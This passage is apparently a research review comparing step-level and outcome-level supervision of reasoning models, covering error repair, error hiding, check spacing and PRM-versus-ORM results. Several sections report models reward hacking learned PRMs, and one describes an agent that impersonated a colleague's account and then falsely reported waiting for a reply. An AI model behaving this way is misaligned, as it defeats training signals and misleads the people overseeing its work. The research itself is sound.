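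The rate of wrong steps among chains with right answers doesn't show how often a wrong step is harmless, because it leaves out the chains where a wrong step led to a wrong answer. Arcuschin and colleagues have a small sample that includes such chains. They generated two new chains for each of the 13 Putnam problems on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached the right answer by an illogical shortcut. Of these 26 chains, 17 contained a shortcut, and only 5 of those 17 reached the right answer, compared with 8 of the 9 without a shortcut.

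So about 29% of the chains with a shortcut ended in the right answer, not far from the 22% of flawed physics solutions that did. The counts are tiny, and the shortcuts may have been more frequent on the harder of the 13 problems. Still, they suggest that on difficult problems most serious errors lead to a wrong answer, but a substantial minority don't.

### Can a reader at the end still find the error?

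A wrong step that remains on the page should be as easy to find at the end of the chain as when the model wrote it, but in practice a reader may rely on other clues, such as the correct answer. Yeadon and colleagues gave the physics solutions to eight language models and asked each to find the first error. The models' average balanced accuracy was 0.637 without the correct answer and 0.796 with it. Balanced accuracy averages the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed, so guessing would score 0.5.

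The improvement came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share flagged rose by 30 percentage points. Among solutions that reached the right answer through a false step, the share flagged fell by 8 points (95% interval from −20 to +3). Knowing the answer gave no detectable help in finding these errors, which an answer key can't catch.

The researchers then changed the answer presented as correct but left the solutions unchanged. When they presented a flawed solution's own wrong answer as correct, the checkers flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these solutions than with the true answer, and 39 points fewer than with no answer. When they gave a false answer alongside sound solutions, the share flagged rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases the checker placed the supposed error at a step inside the reasoning. The checkers were evidently using the answer to decide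 whether the reasoning contained an error, and sometimes blamed a correct step.

For these checkers, whether a wrong step stays detectable depends largely on the final answer, even though they have the whole argument. Although the experiment did not include human checkers, it gives reason for caution about reference solutions, which the annotators of *ProcessBench* also had. A reference solution can help a person check the steps, but it also reveals whether the answer is right.

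An error's position may also affect how noticeable it is. *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) found that errors planted near the end of a medical argument lowered its quality score more than errors near the beginning. The paper suggests that human and automatic evaluators may give more weight to what they read last. If so, an early error becomes less noticeable as the chain grows. The paper also suggests that a corrupted conclusion may make the whole argument worse, however noticeable the error is. Quality scores can't distinguish between these explanations, because an evaluator may notice an early error and still consider it minor.

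Zhu and colleagues measured how uncertain a model was about each word before writing it. This uncertainty rose sharply where a failure began and then eased, although it stayed higher in invalid paragraphs than in valid ones. The finished text doesn't show this signal, but a developer can preserve it by recording the model's word probabilities as it writes, much as a factory might keep a drill's readings after the part has moved on. The evidence comes from one small model and covers only errors that prevented a right answer, so it doesn't show whether errors the model later corrects produce the same pattern.

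## How does the best placement change if errors are repaired or hidden?

When an end check finds few early errors, it can't show whether the model repaired them or they became harder to see. The difference matters because repair is a reason to check less often along the way, while hiding is a reason to check more often. The calculations below are original illustrations with assumed rates, not published results.

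### Errors that the model repairs

Suppose each later step has the same probability r of repairing an existing error. An error made k steps before the end then survives into the answer with probability

(1 − r)^k.

If each later step has a 5% chance (r) of repairing an error, an error 20 steps from the end survives 36% of the time, and one 2 steps from the end survives 90% of the time. Late errors therefore do more harm to the answer.

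A repair rate of 5% per step is plausible for reasoning models. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), 40.8% of reasoning models' chains with at least one detected failure still reached the right answer on MATH-500, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. If ten steps remained after the failure on average, which is a guess, the repair rates would be 5.1% and 1.9% per step. These rates may be too high, because a chain can also reach the right answer by luck.

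*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) models a chain as switching between a good state, with no unresolved error, and a bad state. Each step has a "break" probability of spoiling a good chain and a "repair" probability of restoring a bad one. If these are constant at g and r, the share of bad chains settles at g/(g + r). With a 1% break probability and a 5% repair probability, about 17% of chains are bad in the long run. Without repair, about 63% would be bad after 100 steps.

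Repair also changes the spacing. The earlier 100-step chain has a 1% error rate, and each check costs as much as 4 steps. Each check shows whether the work contains an unrepaired error, and if it does, the model redoes the steps since the previous check. The table gives the expected cost in steps of generation.

| Steps between checks | No repair | 5% repair rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 505 | 505 |
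| 10 | 155 | 152 |
| 20 | **147** | 136 |
| 50 | 179 | 128 |
| 100 (end only) | 284 | **125** |

The best of these plans has five checks when errors aren't repaired and a single check at the end when they are. At a repair rate of 3%, one, two, three or four evenly spaced checks all cost about 138.

When the model repairs some of its own errors, checks at intermediate steps lose value because they flag errors that the model would have fixed anyway. With 20 steps left and a 5% chance of repair at each step, the model would fix 64% of the errors present by the end. For a developer who cares only about the answer, flagging one of those is a false alarm.

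### Why can early errors still do more damage?

A constant repair rate fits one experiment well. When *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* planted wrong numbers at steps 2, 3 and 4 of four-step solutions, the model lost about 15%, 31% and 54% of the answers it had previously got right. A repair rate of 46% per step predicts 16%, 29% and 54%, if the model's first continuation after the error counts as one chance to repair it. But the paper's appendix reports accuracy drops of about 60, 60 and 62 points for numeric errors at the same three steps, which would imply almost no repair. The good fit is weak evidence because the two sets of figures are hard to reconcile.

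Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found the opposite pattern. They took chains in which the small model Gemma-2-9B had reached the right answer, planted one wrong step, deleted the steps after it and let the model continue. The planted error led to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time when it came a quarter of the way through the chain and 22.5% when it came three quarters of the way through. The rate was 19.7% with one or two steps left and 41.0% with nine or more.

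Repair alone can't explain that, since the model has more chances to repair an error when more steps remain. Late errors may come after the model has already settled on its answer.

The repair rate also depends on problem difficulty, so a single rate for all problems would be misleading. Planted errors led to wrong answers in 3.9% of cases on grade-school problems and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The second figure is probably too high, because the automatic scoring marked some right answers as wrong. On a random sample, human annotators put the rate at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. They found no such scoring errors among the grade-school problems. In Jia and Mu's statistical model, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of planted error for 0.8%.

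The findings would fit together if the repair rate also depended on the kind of error. A slip such as 72 − 8 = 66 conflicts with numbers still on the page, so any later step might expose it. A misreading of the question is harder to notice because all the later work agrees with it. Suppose the model repairs slips at a rate of 20% per step and never repairs misreadings. Suppose also that misreadings make up 80% of errors at the start of a 20-step chain but only 20% of later ones. The share of errors that survive is then

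- 80% for errors at the start
- 29% for errors 10 steps from the end
- 71% for errors 2 steps from the end.

Errors near either end of the chain are dangerous, while those in the middle are fairly safe. This would explain why slips planted late in the chain can do the most harm, while Liao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues trace many natural failures to the start. The explanation remains a conjecture because none of these studies measured repair rates separately for slips and misreadings.

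Later steps in a chain can also spoil a right answer. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the first complete solution in a chain with the alternatives that the model tried afterwards, testing five models on AIME problems and graduate-level science questions. Among cases that were not right throughout, the later attempts fixed a wrong first solution in 0.9% to 7.1% and spoiled a right one in 13.0% to 21.2%. If later attempts spoil right answers that much more often than they fix wrong ones, the best place for the final check is immediately after the first complete solution.

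### Errors that become harder to see

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some software was located. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A checker who read only the last few turns would see an agent waiting for a reply and miss the error.

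Suppose that each later step multiplies the chance of detecting an error by s, and that a check always detects an error made in the step just before it. If errors are equally likely at every step, a check every W steps catches on average

(1 − s^W) / (W(1 − s))

of them. With s = 0.9, this is 82% for a check every 5 steps and 44% for a check every 20. A single check at the end of a 100-step chain catches only 10%, even though every error is still there. However long the chain, that check catches only about as many errors as the model makes in ten steps, because 1/(1 − s) is 10. If the checks work like the specialised stations of Mirchandani and colleagues and see only the latest step, s is 0 and a check every 20 steps catches 5%.

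Hiding also makes the best interval between checks depend again on how much harm a missed error does, because each check now has to catch errors before they are hidden. Suppose again that the error rate is 1% and a check takes as much work as 4 steps, and ignore rework. The best interval is about 13 steps if a missed error is as bad as wasting 100 steps, and 3 steps if it is as bad as wasting 1,000.

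For expensive human checks, the same model gives a simple condition. A check catches at most the errors from about ten steps, which at a 1% error rate is one error per ten checks. It pays only if an escape costs more than ten checks. In general, with c as the cost of a check and K as the cost of an escape, checking pays only if

c < gK / (1 − s).

With a written chain, it is usually less expensive to have the checker read the earlier steps as well. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model, Claude, annotate 95 failed agent runs. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. So a checker who read the log would usually have had evidence of the error. These runs all failed, so they can't show how often agents recover.

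By the time someone reads the log at the end, it may be too late to undo the damage. Restoring the agent's state to the point before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

Repair and hiding can also act together, for example when r is 5% and s is 0.9. An error then escapes when the model fails to repair it and the end check misses it.

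| Steps from the end | Still in the work | Seen by the end check, if still there | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 81% | 17% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | **39%** |
| 20 | 36% | 12% | 31% |
| 40 | 13% | 1% | 13% |

Errors made about ten steps from the end are the most dangerous, because they are already hard to see and the model has had little time to repair them. If the two checks err independently, one extra check prevents the most escapes, roughly a quarter, when placed about six steps before the end. It would prevent far fewer halfway through a 100-step chain, because the model would repair most of the errors the check found there anyway.

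### One error that causes others

So far, errors have occurred independently. Suppose instead that 5% of steps are wrong, but the errors come in groups of five, each started by one root error. A first-error label that leads the model to fix the root can then remove all five errors, while a label on the last error removes only one. A group is also easier to notice, since a reader with an independent 30% chance of catching each wrong step has an 83% chance of catching at least one of the five. That advantage is lost if the later steps are valid except for a wrong number carried over from an earlier step, like steps 3 and 4 of the original pen solution.

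The right spacing between checks depends on the number of roots. In this example, a new group starts about every 100 steps, so with a check cost of 4 the square-root rule gives an interval of 20 steps. A developer who counted every wrong step as a separate incident would estimate an average of one error every 20 steps and check every 9 steps, more than twice as often as necessary.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), like Uesato and colleagues, defines every partial chain after the first error as wrong. This definition makes labels after the first error unnecessary, but it also rules out later steps repairing the error.

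The share of later errors that result from the first one varies a lot between tasks. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), models made an error in 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of steps that followed an error. The error rate nearly tripled after an error, but 91% of errors were still followed by a correct step. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) describes a run of 64 additions in which each result fed into later ones. The first error, at step 14, was one of 19 that occurred because the model no longer had access to a number it needed. Another 26 steps were wrong because they used an earlier wrong result. Fixing the first error would not have prevented the other 18 lost-access errors, because they had the same cause as the first error but didn't result from it.

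Earlier errors in its context can also make a model less accurate on later steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total. They edited the record of the models' earlier answers and scored each addition on its own, so a wrong starting total didn't count against the model. The more wrong answers the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This happened in larger models too, but largely not in reasoning models. The first error therefore probably does more harm in a model that doesn't reason before it answers.

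Jiang and colleagues grouped the errors in Qwen3-8B's chains into trees, each containing a root error and the errors that followed from it. On GSM8K, the first solution had an average of 1.1 trees with 2.1 errors each, so a first-error label would mark the source of nearly all the errors. On AIME problems, the averages were 6.9 trees and 7.1 errors per tree, so the label would mark the source of only about a seventh of them. These figures are rough because a language model decided which error caused which. Correcting a root error slowed the appearance of new errors even after the root had led to others, but correcting only its descendants did not. On hard problems, then, the most valuable labels are those on the root errors, and the first error is only one of several.

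In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether labels after the first error are redundant. They trained three PRMs on long chains labelled by the reasoning model o1. One learned from every step, and another only from the steps up to the first error. The third learned from first-error labels on additional solutions, to match the total number of labels used for the every-step PRM. Each PRM then picked the best of 64 solutions.

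| Labels used for training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 79.2% | 23.3% |
| Up to the first error | 78.0% | 20.0% |
| Up to the first error, with more solutions | 79.2% | 16.7% |

On MATH-500, a label after the first error helped about as much as a label from a new solution. On AIME, which has only 30 problems, the largest gap was two problems. Later labels clearly had some use, although the gain from adding them was small. They may also take less work than labels on a new solution, because the labeler has already read the problem and the first part of the chain.

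Failures on large computers also cluster, for example when a broken cooling system crashes one machine after another. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues describe schemes that save work at one interval in normal periods and at another during a cascade, but the best general strategy remains an open problem. A similar scheme for reasoning chains would check steps more closely for a while after each error.

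### A right answer or right reasoning?

Suppose the model writes 72 − 8 = 66, openly corrects it, and finishes with the right profit. A first-error label and the filter by Xie and colleagues both count the subtraction as wrong. Yang and colleagues do too, but they also mark the correction and the steps after it as right.

A repaired error is harmless if the developer wants only the right answer. If the developer wants sound reasoning, the chain still contains a false statement. An editor could delete the mistake if the correction is explicit, but after a silent correction the written argument doesn't support the answer. When the aim is sound reasoning, the calculation should ignore the repair rate. In the 100-step example, the developer should therefore use the no-repair column and check every 20 steps instead of only at the end.

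PRMs often fail to separate the two aims. Yang and colleagues tested three of them on solutions with correct answers. The best PRM accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of those in which the model had made a mistake and corrected it. The worst accepted 79% and 27%. Rejecting a repaired solution is a false alarm if only the answer matters, but may be reasonable if every step has to be right.

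### What to measure

A developer can also estimate the repair rate per step with the test suggested earlier, in which the model continues from just after a known error, by recording when the work becomes sound again. *Failure as a Process* (2026) does something similar for coding agents, counting the steps they need to recover in runs that eventually succeed. An estimate of the repair rate has to include failed runs too, or it will be too high. Developers can't get this rate from labels that stop at the first error.

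To measure hiding, a developer could show checkers the same error at different distances from where they start reading. The final answer should stay the same, because checkers use it as a clue. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) uses a suitable kind of test, in which the researchers damage the reasoning but leave the right answer in place, so a checker who rejects the solution must have looked at the reasoning.

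*ReCAPA* (2026) defines two useful quantities for describing how errors cluster: how much more likely an error becomes k steps after another one, and how fast that extra risk fades. It also matters whether a restart works. In *Constraint-Anchored Reasoning Traces* (2026), a system caught 187 errors in reasoning about images and sent the model back each time. The final answer was still wrong in 23 cases, and in 15 of those the model had made essentially the same error again.

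| Departure from the classical model | Effect on an end check | Effect on spacing | Quantity to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair, if only the answer matters | Fewer errors left to catch, most of them late | Wider, often a single check at the end | Repair rate per step, by kind of error and difficulty |
| Repair, if the reasoning matters | Must also find errors that the model repaired | None | Share of wrong steps left in the text, with and without an explicit correction |
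| Hiding | Misses early errors that are still there | Closer, especially if escapes are expensive | Fall in the detection rate with each later step |
| Clustering | Several chances to notice each group | Wider than the number of wrong steps suggests, but closer just after an error | Roots per chain, errors per root and success rate of restarts |

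## What have direct comparisons of step labels and outcome labels found?

Screening theory predicts that step labels are worth less when a reliable final check is available. Whether an experiment tests this prediction depends on how the labels are used. If a developer trains a model on problems with known answers, an answer key can grade every chain, so the final check is reliable. There is no key for a new problem, and a reward model may have to choose among several finished solutions. A developer who only wants right answers should therefore gain less from using step labels to train the model than from using them to help choose among its solutions.

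A fair comparison is also hard to design. Researchers can give both methods the same solutions, the same number of labels or the same amount of human work. The same solutions can yield different numbers of labels, since an eleven-step solution can have eleven step labels but only one outcome label.

### Grade-school mathematics

Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison in 2022, using a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. They measured final-answer error, which is the share of problems with a wrong answer, and reasoning error, which is the share of solutions with right answers that contain at least one wrong step. They estimated reasoning error by having people read 200 such solutions from each model.

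The study tested two forms each of process and outcome supervision. For process supervision, one model learned to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K, and a PRM learned from 9,856 human step labels on 1,560 solutions. For outcome supervision, one model learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer, and an ORM learned from 96 solutions to each of about 7,100 problems. A program labelled all of these roughly 680,000 solutions.

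| How the model learned | How it chose among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement on final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement from the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
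| Imitation, then reinforcement from the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers produced nearly as many right answers as imitation with far less supervision, since an answer takes one to four tokens (words or parts of words) and a worked solution takes hundreds. But more of its right answers came from bad reasoning. The size of that difference is uncertain because two people read each solution and often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would fall to 7.9% if we counted only the errors that both readers marked, and rise to 31.7% if we counted every error that either reader marked.

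The fourth and fifth rows are the better test of step labels. When the PRM and ORM chose among solutions from the same model, the PRM's final-answer error was 0.7 points lower. Its reasoning error was 0.9 points lower, or about two solutions in 200. The comparison did not match the number of labels or their cost. The ORM was trained on over 400 times as many solutions. The PRM started from the ORM's parameters, so it benefited from both kinds of label, but its nearly 10,000 human labels added little to a good ORM.

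One reason is that the ORM had learned to judge steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer itself. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

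The PRM had no advantage over the ORM as a source of reward in training. When the model gave a single answer to each problem, its error was 35.0% after training on final-answer reward, 34.4% with the PRM and 31.2% with the ORM. The procedures differed, because the PRM picked the best of 96 candidates for each next step while the ORM picked the best of 96 complete solutions. In early tests, choosing after every step also raised final-answer error by 1% to 2% compared with choosing among finished solutions, which agrees with the prediction that the check belongs at the end.

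Based on these results, Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. This rule is close to screening theory. The GSM8K answer key is such a measure for a developer who wants right answers, but it is incomplete for one who wants sound reasoning.

### 800,000 labels on competition mathematics

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, covers solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH. The labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a valid but unhelpful step. The team gave them the right final answer but no worked solution, to avoid biasing them towards one method. Before starting, each labeler had to agree with the researchers on at least 75%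 of 30 test questions.

The labeling method changed during the project. At first, people judged several alternative next steps at each point, and the solution continued from a step they approved. This was slow and repetitive and produced only about 5% of the labels. For the rest, people read finished solutions and stopped at the first wrong step. This in effect moved inspection from along the line to the end of it, which is the better choice under the theory when steps are cheap to generate and inspection visits are expensive.

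Stopping at the first error also made the two kinds of label easier to compare. Both indicate whether every step in a solution is right, and if a step is wrong, step labels also give the position of the first error.

In the large comparison, reward models built from GPT-4 chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems.

| How the solution was chosen | MATH problems solved | Newer science and mathematics exams |
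|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| ORM | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| PRM | 78.2% | 72.9% |

The PRM's lead over the ORM on MATH was 29 problems, and it grew with the number of candidates. On the Advanced Placement exams in calculus, chemistry and physics, the ORM did worse than a majority vote, which needs no labels.

This comparison did not match the two models on the number of training solutions or on cost. The ORM was trained on 100 random, program-labelled solutions per problem, over ten times as many as the PRM. The team picked the PRM's training solutions for being convincing but wrong, so only 14.2% of them ended in the right answer. The two training sets had no solutions in common. The PRM's lead could therefore come from the kind of label, the choice of solutions, or both.

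A smaller experiment separated the two. Lightman and colleagues used the large PRM in place of human labelers to train small reward models. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and labelled the same solutions in three ways:

- with step labels from the large PRM
- with one overall verdict from the large PRM
- with a check of the final answer.

The reward models trained on step labels were best at choosing solutions at every training set size. Those trained on the PRM's overall label for each solution came next, ahead of those trained on the answer check, because the PRM labeled as wrong many solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

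This is the fairest of the early comparisons, because it used the same solutions for both kinds of label. It did not match the number of judgements, since each solution had several step labels. It matched labelling effort only for problems without an answer key, where judging the whole solution takes a person about as much work as labelling the first error.

Checking the reasoning at the end of a chain was more useful than checking only the answer, as the screening calculations would suggest. Knowing the position of an error also helped, because the reward model was learning from the labels. The screening theory does not cover this benefit, since in screening the position of an error adds nothing to the decision to reject a chain.

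Step labels should matter most where no answer key exists, and the small experiment also comes closest of these comparisons to testing that case. Researchers grade their results with answer keys, so they nearly always test on problems where the final check is reliable. In the small experiment, the large PRM's overall verdicts stand in for human outcome labels on problems without a key, although the solutions came from problems that had one.

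Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of the GSM8K study by Uesato and colleagues to scale. In their small experiment, a little process supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which resembles the earlier result. They also write that process supervision reached this performance with less data, whereas Uesato and colleagues report that outcome supervision needed fewer labels. Both claims are correct because they describe different experiments. The PRM in the study by Lightman and colleagues learned from far fewer solutions than the ORM, while imitation in the GSM8K study needed far more text per problem than training on answers.

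### DeepSeek's case for final answers

OpenAI's team had left the model that generated the solutions unchanged. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) described what happened when the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its solution-generating model with a reward for the final answer and no step labels.

The first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote 16 solutions to each problem. A program rewarded correct solutions, checking mathematics answers against a key and running code against test cases. A second reward, with the same weight, was for placing the reasoning between set markers. Training then raised the probability of the solutions that scored above the average of the 16. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The solutions grew longer, and the model began to recheck its work and try other approaches, although nobody had labelled those habits as good.

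The run had 10,400 training steps with 512 solutions each, or about 5.3 million solutions. That is about 70 times the number in the filtered PRM800K. People couldn't label that many chains, so process supervision in such a run has to come from a learned PRM, with whatever mistakes the PRM makes.

DeepSeek had tried PRMs and gave three reasons for dropping them:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
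- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels don't scale.
- A learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the whole process.

The company acknowledged that PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but found that in large-scale reinforcement learning their advantages were small compared with the extra computation they required. The paper lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts, though it adds that others may still succeed. It gives no scores for the PRM runs and makes no head-to-head comparison under matched conditions, so the finding rests on a capable team's reported experience.

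The third reason is not specific to steps either, since DeepSeek also rejected learned outcome models for reasoning tasks on the same grounds. It did use learned reward models for the helpfulness and safety of general answers, but it limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in the final stage because longer use risked reward hacking. DeepSeek was therefore mainly choosing a program that is hard to fool over a learned checker that is easier to fool, rather than outcomes over steps.

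This fits the prediction well, since the final check was accurate and took almost no effort. But rewarding correct answers did not ensure that the reasoning was readable, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's was often hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, the company added further stages of training for its successor, DeepSeek-R1. These included a reward for keeping to one language, and that reward slightly lowered performance.

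### Choosing among finished solutions since 2025

Later comparisons of ORMs and PRMs have mostly found smaller gaps than OpenAI did. In *SPARE*, Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2026) had a language model compare each step with a reference solution and label it right or wrong. They sampled 20 solutions per problem from Llama-3 8B and labelled the same solutions both by step and by final answer. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly when each reward model, alone or combined with voting, picked one solution.

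| Task | Majority vote | ORM | PRM | ORM with voting | PRM with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.9 | 79.7 | 80.0 | 79.8 | **80.3** |
| MATH-500 | 23.4 | 20.2 | 20.9 | 23.8 | **24.1** |
| MuSiQue-Ans, questions that need several facts | 19.7 | 33.4 | **34.9** | 34.8 | 32.1 |
| SpaRP-S, spatial reasoning | 25.4 | 41.7 | **43.7** | 41.7 | 39.6 |

When each reward model uses the method that suits it better, the PRM leads by 0.1 to 2.0 points. On MATH-500, its lead grew from 0.3 to 1.2 points when the number of candidates rose from 20 to 256, which agrees with OpenAI's finding that a PRM is more useful with more candidates. The comparison used the same solutions for both, but the step labels required a worked solution for every problem, while the outcome labels required only an answer.

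Gadetsky and colleagues compared reward models trained on several kinds of label, using eight candidates from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The scores are averages over three sets of problems.

| Source of the labels | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Human step labels, two PRMs | 60.0% and 60.4% |
| Monte Carlo labels (Math-Shepherd) | 60.4% |
| Outcome labels only, two models | 60.0% and 60.1% |
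| No labels | 60.1% |
| A perfect chooser | 69.1% |

The two models trained on outcome labels also score individual steps, because their design lets a developer derive step scores without step labels. Most of these reward models came from different teams and used different data, so the table as a whole is not a controlled comparison. However, one of the PRMs with human labels (60.0%) and the PRM without labels (60.1%) can be compared closely, because they share a design and learned from the same PRM800K solutions. The human labels made no detectable difference to the choice.

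That doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because differences in reward model quality are hard to see with only eight candidates. But it means a developer who samples only a few solutions has little reason to buy step labels for choosing among them. All the reward models in the table scored about nine points below a perfect chooser, so better checking would still help, but more labels of the same kind may not improve it.

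*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) extended the comparison to 14 domains because most evidence for PRMs came from mathematics and neighbouring subjects. It tested an ORM and a PRM that output only a score, and a generative ORM and PRM that write out an assessment. The two score-only models did equally well. The generative PRM wasn't competitive, while the generative ORM improved results in every domain and was the most reliable of the four.

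A generative ORM is like a thorough final inspector. It can examine the whole chain before giving a single verdict, without having to give one on each step. Its success shows that a checker trained on outcome labels can look at more than the final answer.

In this use, no answer key is available when choosing among candidates, so the prediction allowed that step labels could help. They did help in the test with PRM800K and 1,860 candidates. In the later work they helped a little or not at all, apparently because models trained on outcome labels had also become good at final inspection.

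### Rewards during training

When labels are used as a reward, the answer key is available. Screening theory therefore predicts that step labels will add little, but the results of some experiments contradict this.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K and changed only the reward between runs. The step reward was the share of the model's calculations that matched the reference solution, with a penalty for chains more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The model got 63.7% of answers right when trained on the step reward alone, compared with 53.8% when trained on final answers alone.

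| Weight on steps | Weight on the final answer | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | **63.7%** |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

The ten-point gap is large, but there are reasons to be cautious about it. The last calculation in a reference solution normally produces the answer, so the step reward partly checks the answer as well. The dip at a 10% weight has no obvious cause, and the table has one score per reward, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The step reward also required more human work, because somebody had to write a full solution for every problem. Neither reward used human judgements of the model's own steps.

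The quality of the reasoning is even harder to interpret. The paper's abstract says that training on steps produced more valid reasoning, but on 45 sample questions, only 22% of the chains were valid after training on steps alone. That compares with 40% after training on answers alone and 60% with 90% of the weight on steps and the rest on the answer. Training on steps alone also produced chains whose length differed most from the reference, evidently because earning credit for each matching calculation encouraged the model to write too many.

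*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found a similar benefit from combining rewards for steps and final answers on logic puzzles. Training with a reward for final answers only made the model worse at abductive problems, which ask for the best explanation of some facts. Giving a weight of 20% to agreement with the correct steps prevented this decline. The study's main comparisons count an answer as correct only if its steps also pass a check, which favours training on steps.

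Both of those experiments used programs to score steps. Gadetsky and colleagues came closer to testing human labels. They trained three models on the harder MATH problems, with rewards from an answer key, a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels, and their own PRM, which was trained on the same solutions without the labels. The problems and settings were the same for every reward. The table averages the accuracies they reported on three sets of test problems.

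| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 43.2% | 47.7% | 52.6% |
| PRM with human labels | 45.8%* | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| The same PRM, with the key for 10% of the data | 46.5%* | 47.2%* | Collapsed |
| PRM without labels | **47.3%** | **48.6%*** | **54.3%** |

\* Measured at the last point before reward hacking.

For the smallest model, training with the human-labeled PRM scored 2.7 points higher than training with the answer key. That figure is generous because it was measured just before the model learned to exploit the PRM, a point a developer would have to notice. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training collapsed within 50 rounds. The PRM without labels gave better results than the answer key on all three models, although it also led to reward hacking on one of them.

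So step rewards still helped when the final check was reliable, contrary to the simplest reading of the prediction. But the gain didn't come from human labels, because the PRM trained without them did better. These results are evidence that rewarding each step helps, not that humans need to label each step. They also come from fairly small models, while DeepSeek's experience concerns a very large one.

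Rizvi and colleagues tested a milder way to use step labels, training the model to prefer the better of two solutions. In the outcome version, the preferred solution had the right answer and the other had a wrong one. In the step version, the preferred solution also had to have a higher average step score. The step version was 0.3 to 0.9 points more accurate than the outcome version across the four tasks. On GSM8K, the outcome version reached 69.0% and the step version 69.8%, both below the 70.4% reached by simply imitating reference solutions. Step scores added little where the answer already separated the good solution from the bad one, as the theory would predict.

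### Tasks with tools

Agents that use tools are a different case because their runs are long, some steps are expensive or irreversible, and a single reward at the end gives little information about any earlier action. *Process vs. Outcome Reward* (2025), which concerns models that use search engines, lists sparse rewards, unstable training and heavy computation as the drawbacks of training on outcomes alone.

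In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared an outcome reward alone with the sum of an outcome reward and a step reward. A language model judged each action after seeing its result, such as a program's output or a change on a screen.

| Task | Training steps | Outcome only | Outcome and steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME problems, with calls to tools | 250 | 19% | 25% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 120 | 31% | 33% |

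The compared runs used the same number of training steps but not the same amount of computing, because the judge needs its own processors. The larger gain equals about two problems on a 30-problem exam. The screen tasks used for testing were also used in training, so the smaller gain doesn't show that the agent would do better on new tasks.

Unlike labels on written reasoning, the step labels here can draw on fresh evidence about each action. A failed command usually produces an error message, so the judge doesn't have to rely on reading alone. This check takes little enough compute to run at every step, and it requires no human labor. Wang and colleagues got better results by also training the model on short hints that the judge drew from the tool's reply. These hints showed how to change the action as well as whether it had gone wrong.

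Outcome labels can also improve models that check agents' work, though less than they improve models that check mathematics. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to judge finished work and rewarded them only for the final verdict. On agent runs, their accuracy at locating the first error also rose, by 5.4 and 4.5 points for two reasoning models and by 2.5 points for a model that does not reason at length.

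The gains were larger in mathematics than for agents. In mathematics, a judge usually has to check the derivation to reach a verdict. An agent may fail because it never took a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, so there may be no clearly wrong step to find. This difference supports Uesato and colleagues' warning that an ORM's ability to judge steps might not extend beyond mathematics. It is also a reason to expect human step labels to be more useful for agents, but neither study used any.

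### What developers do now

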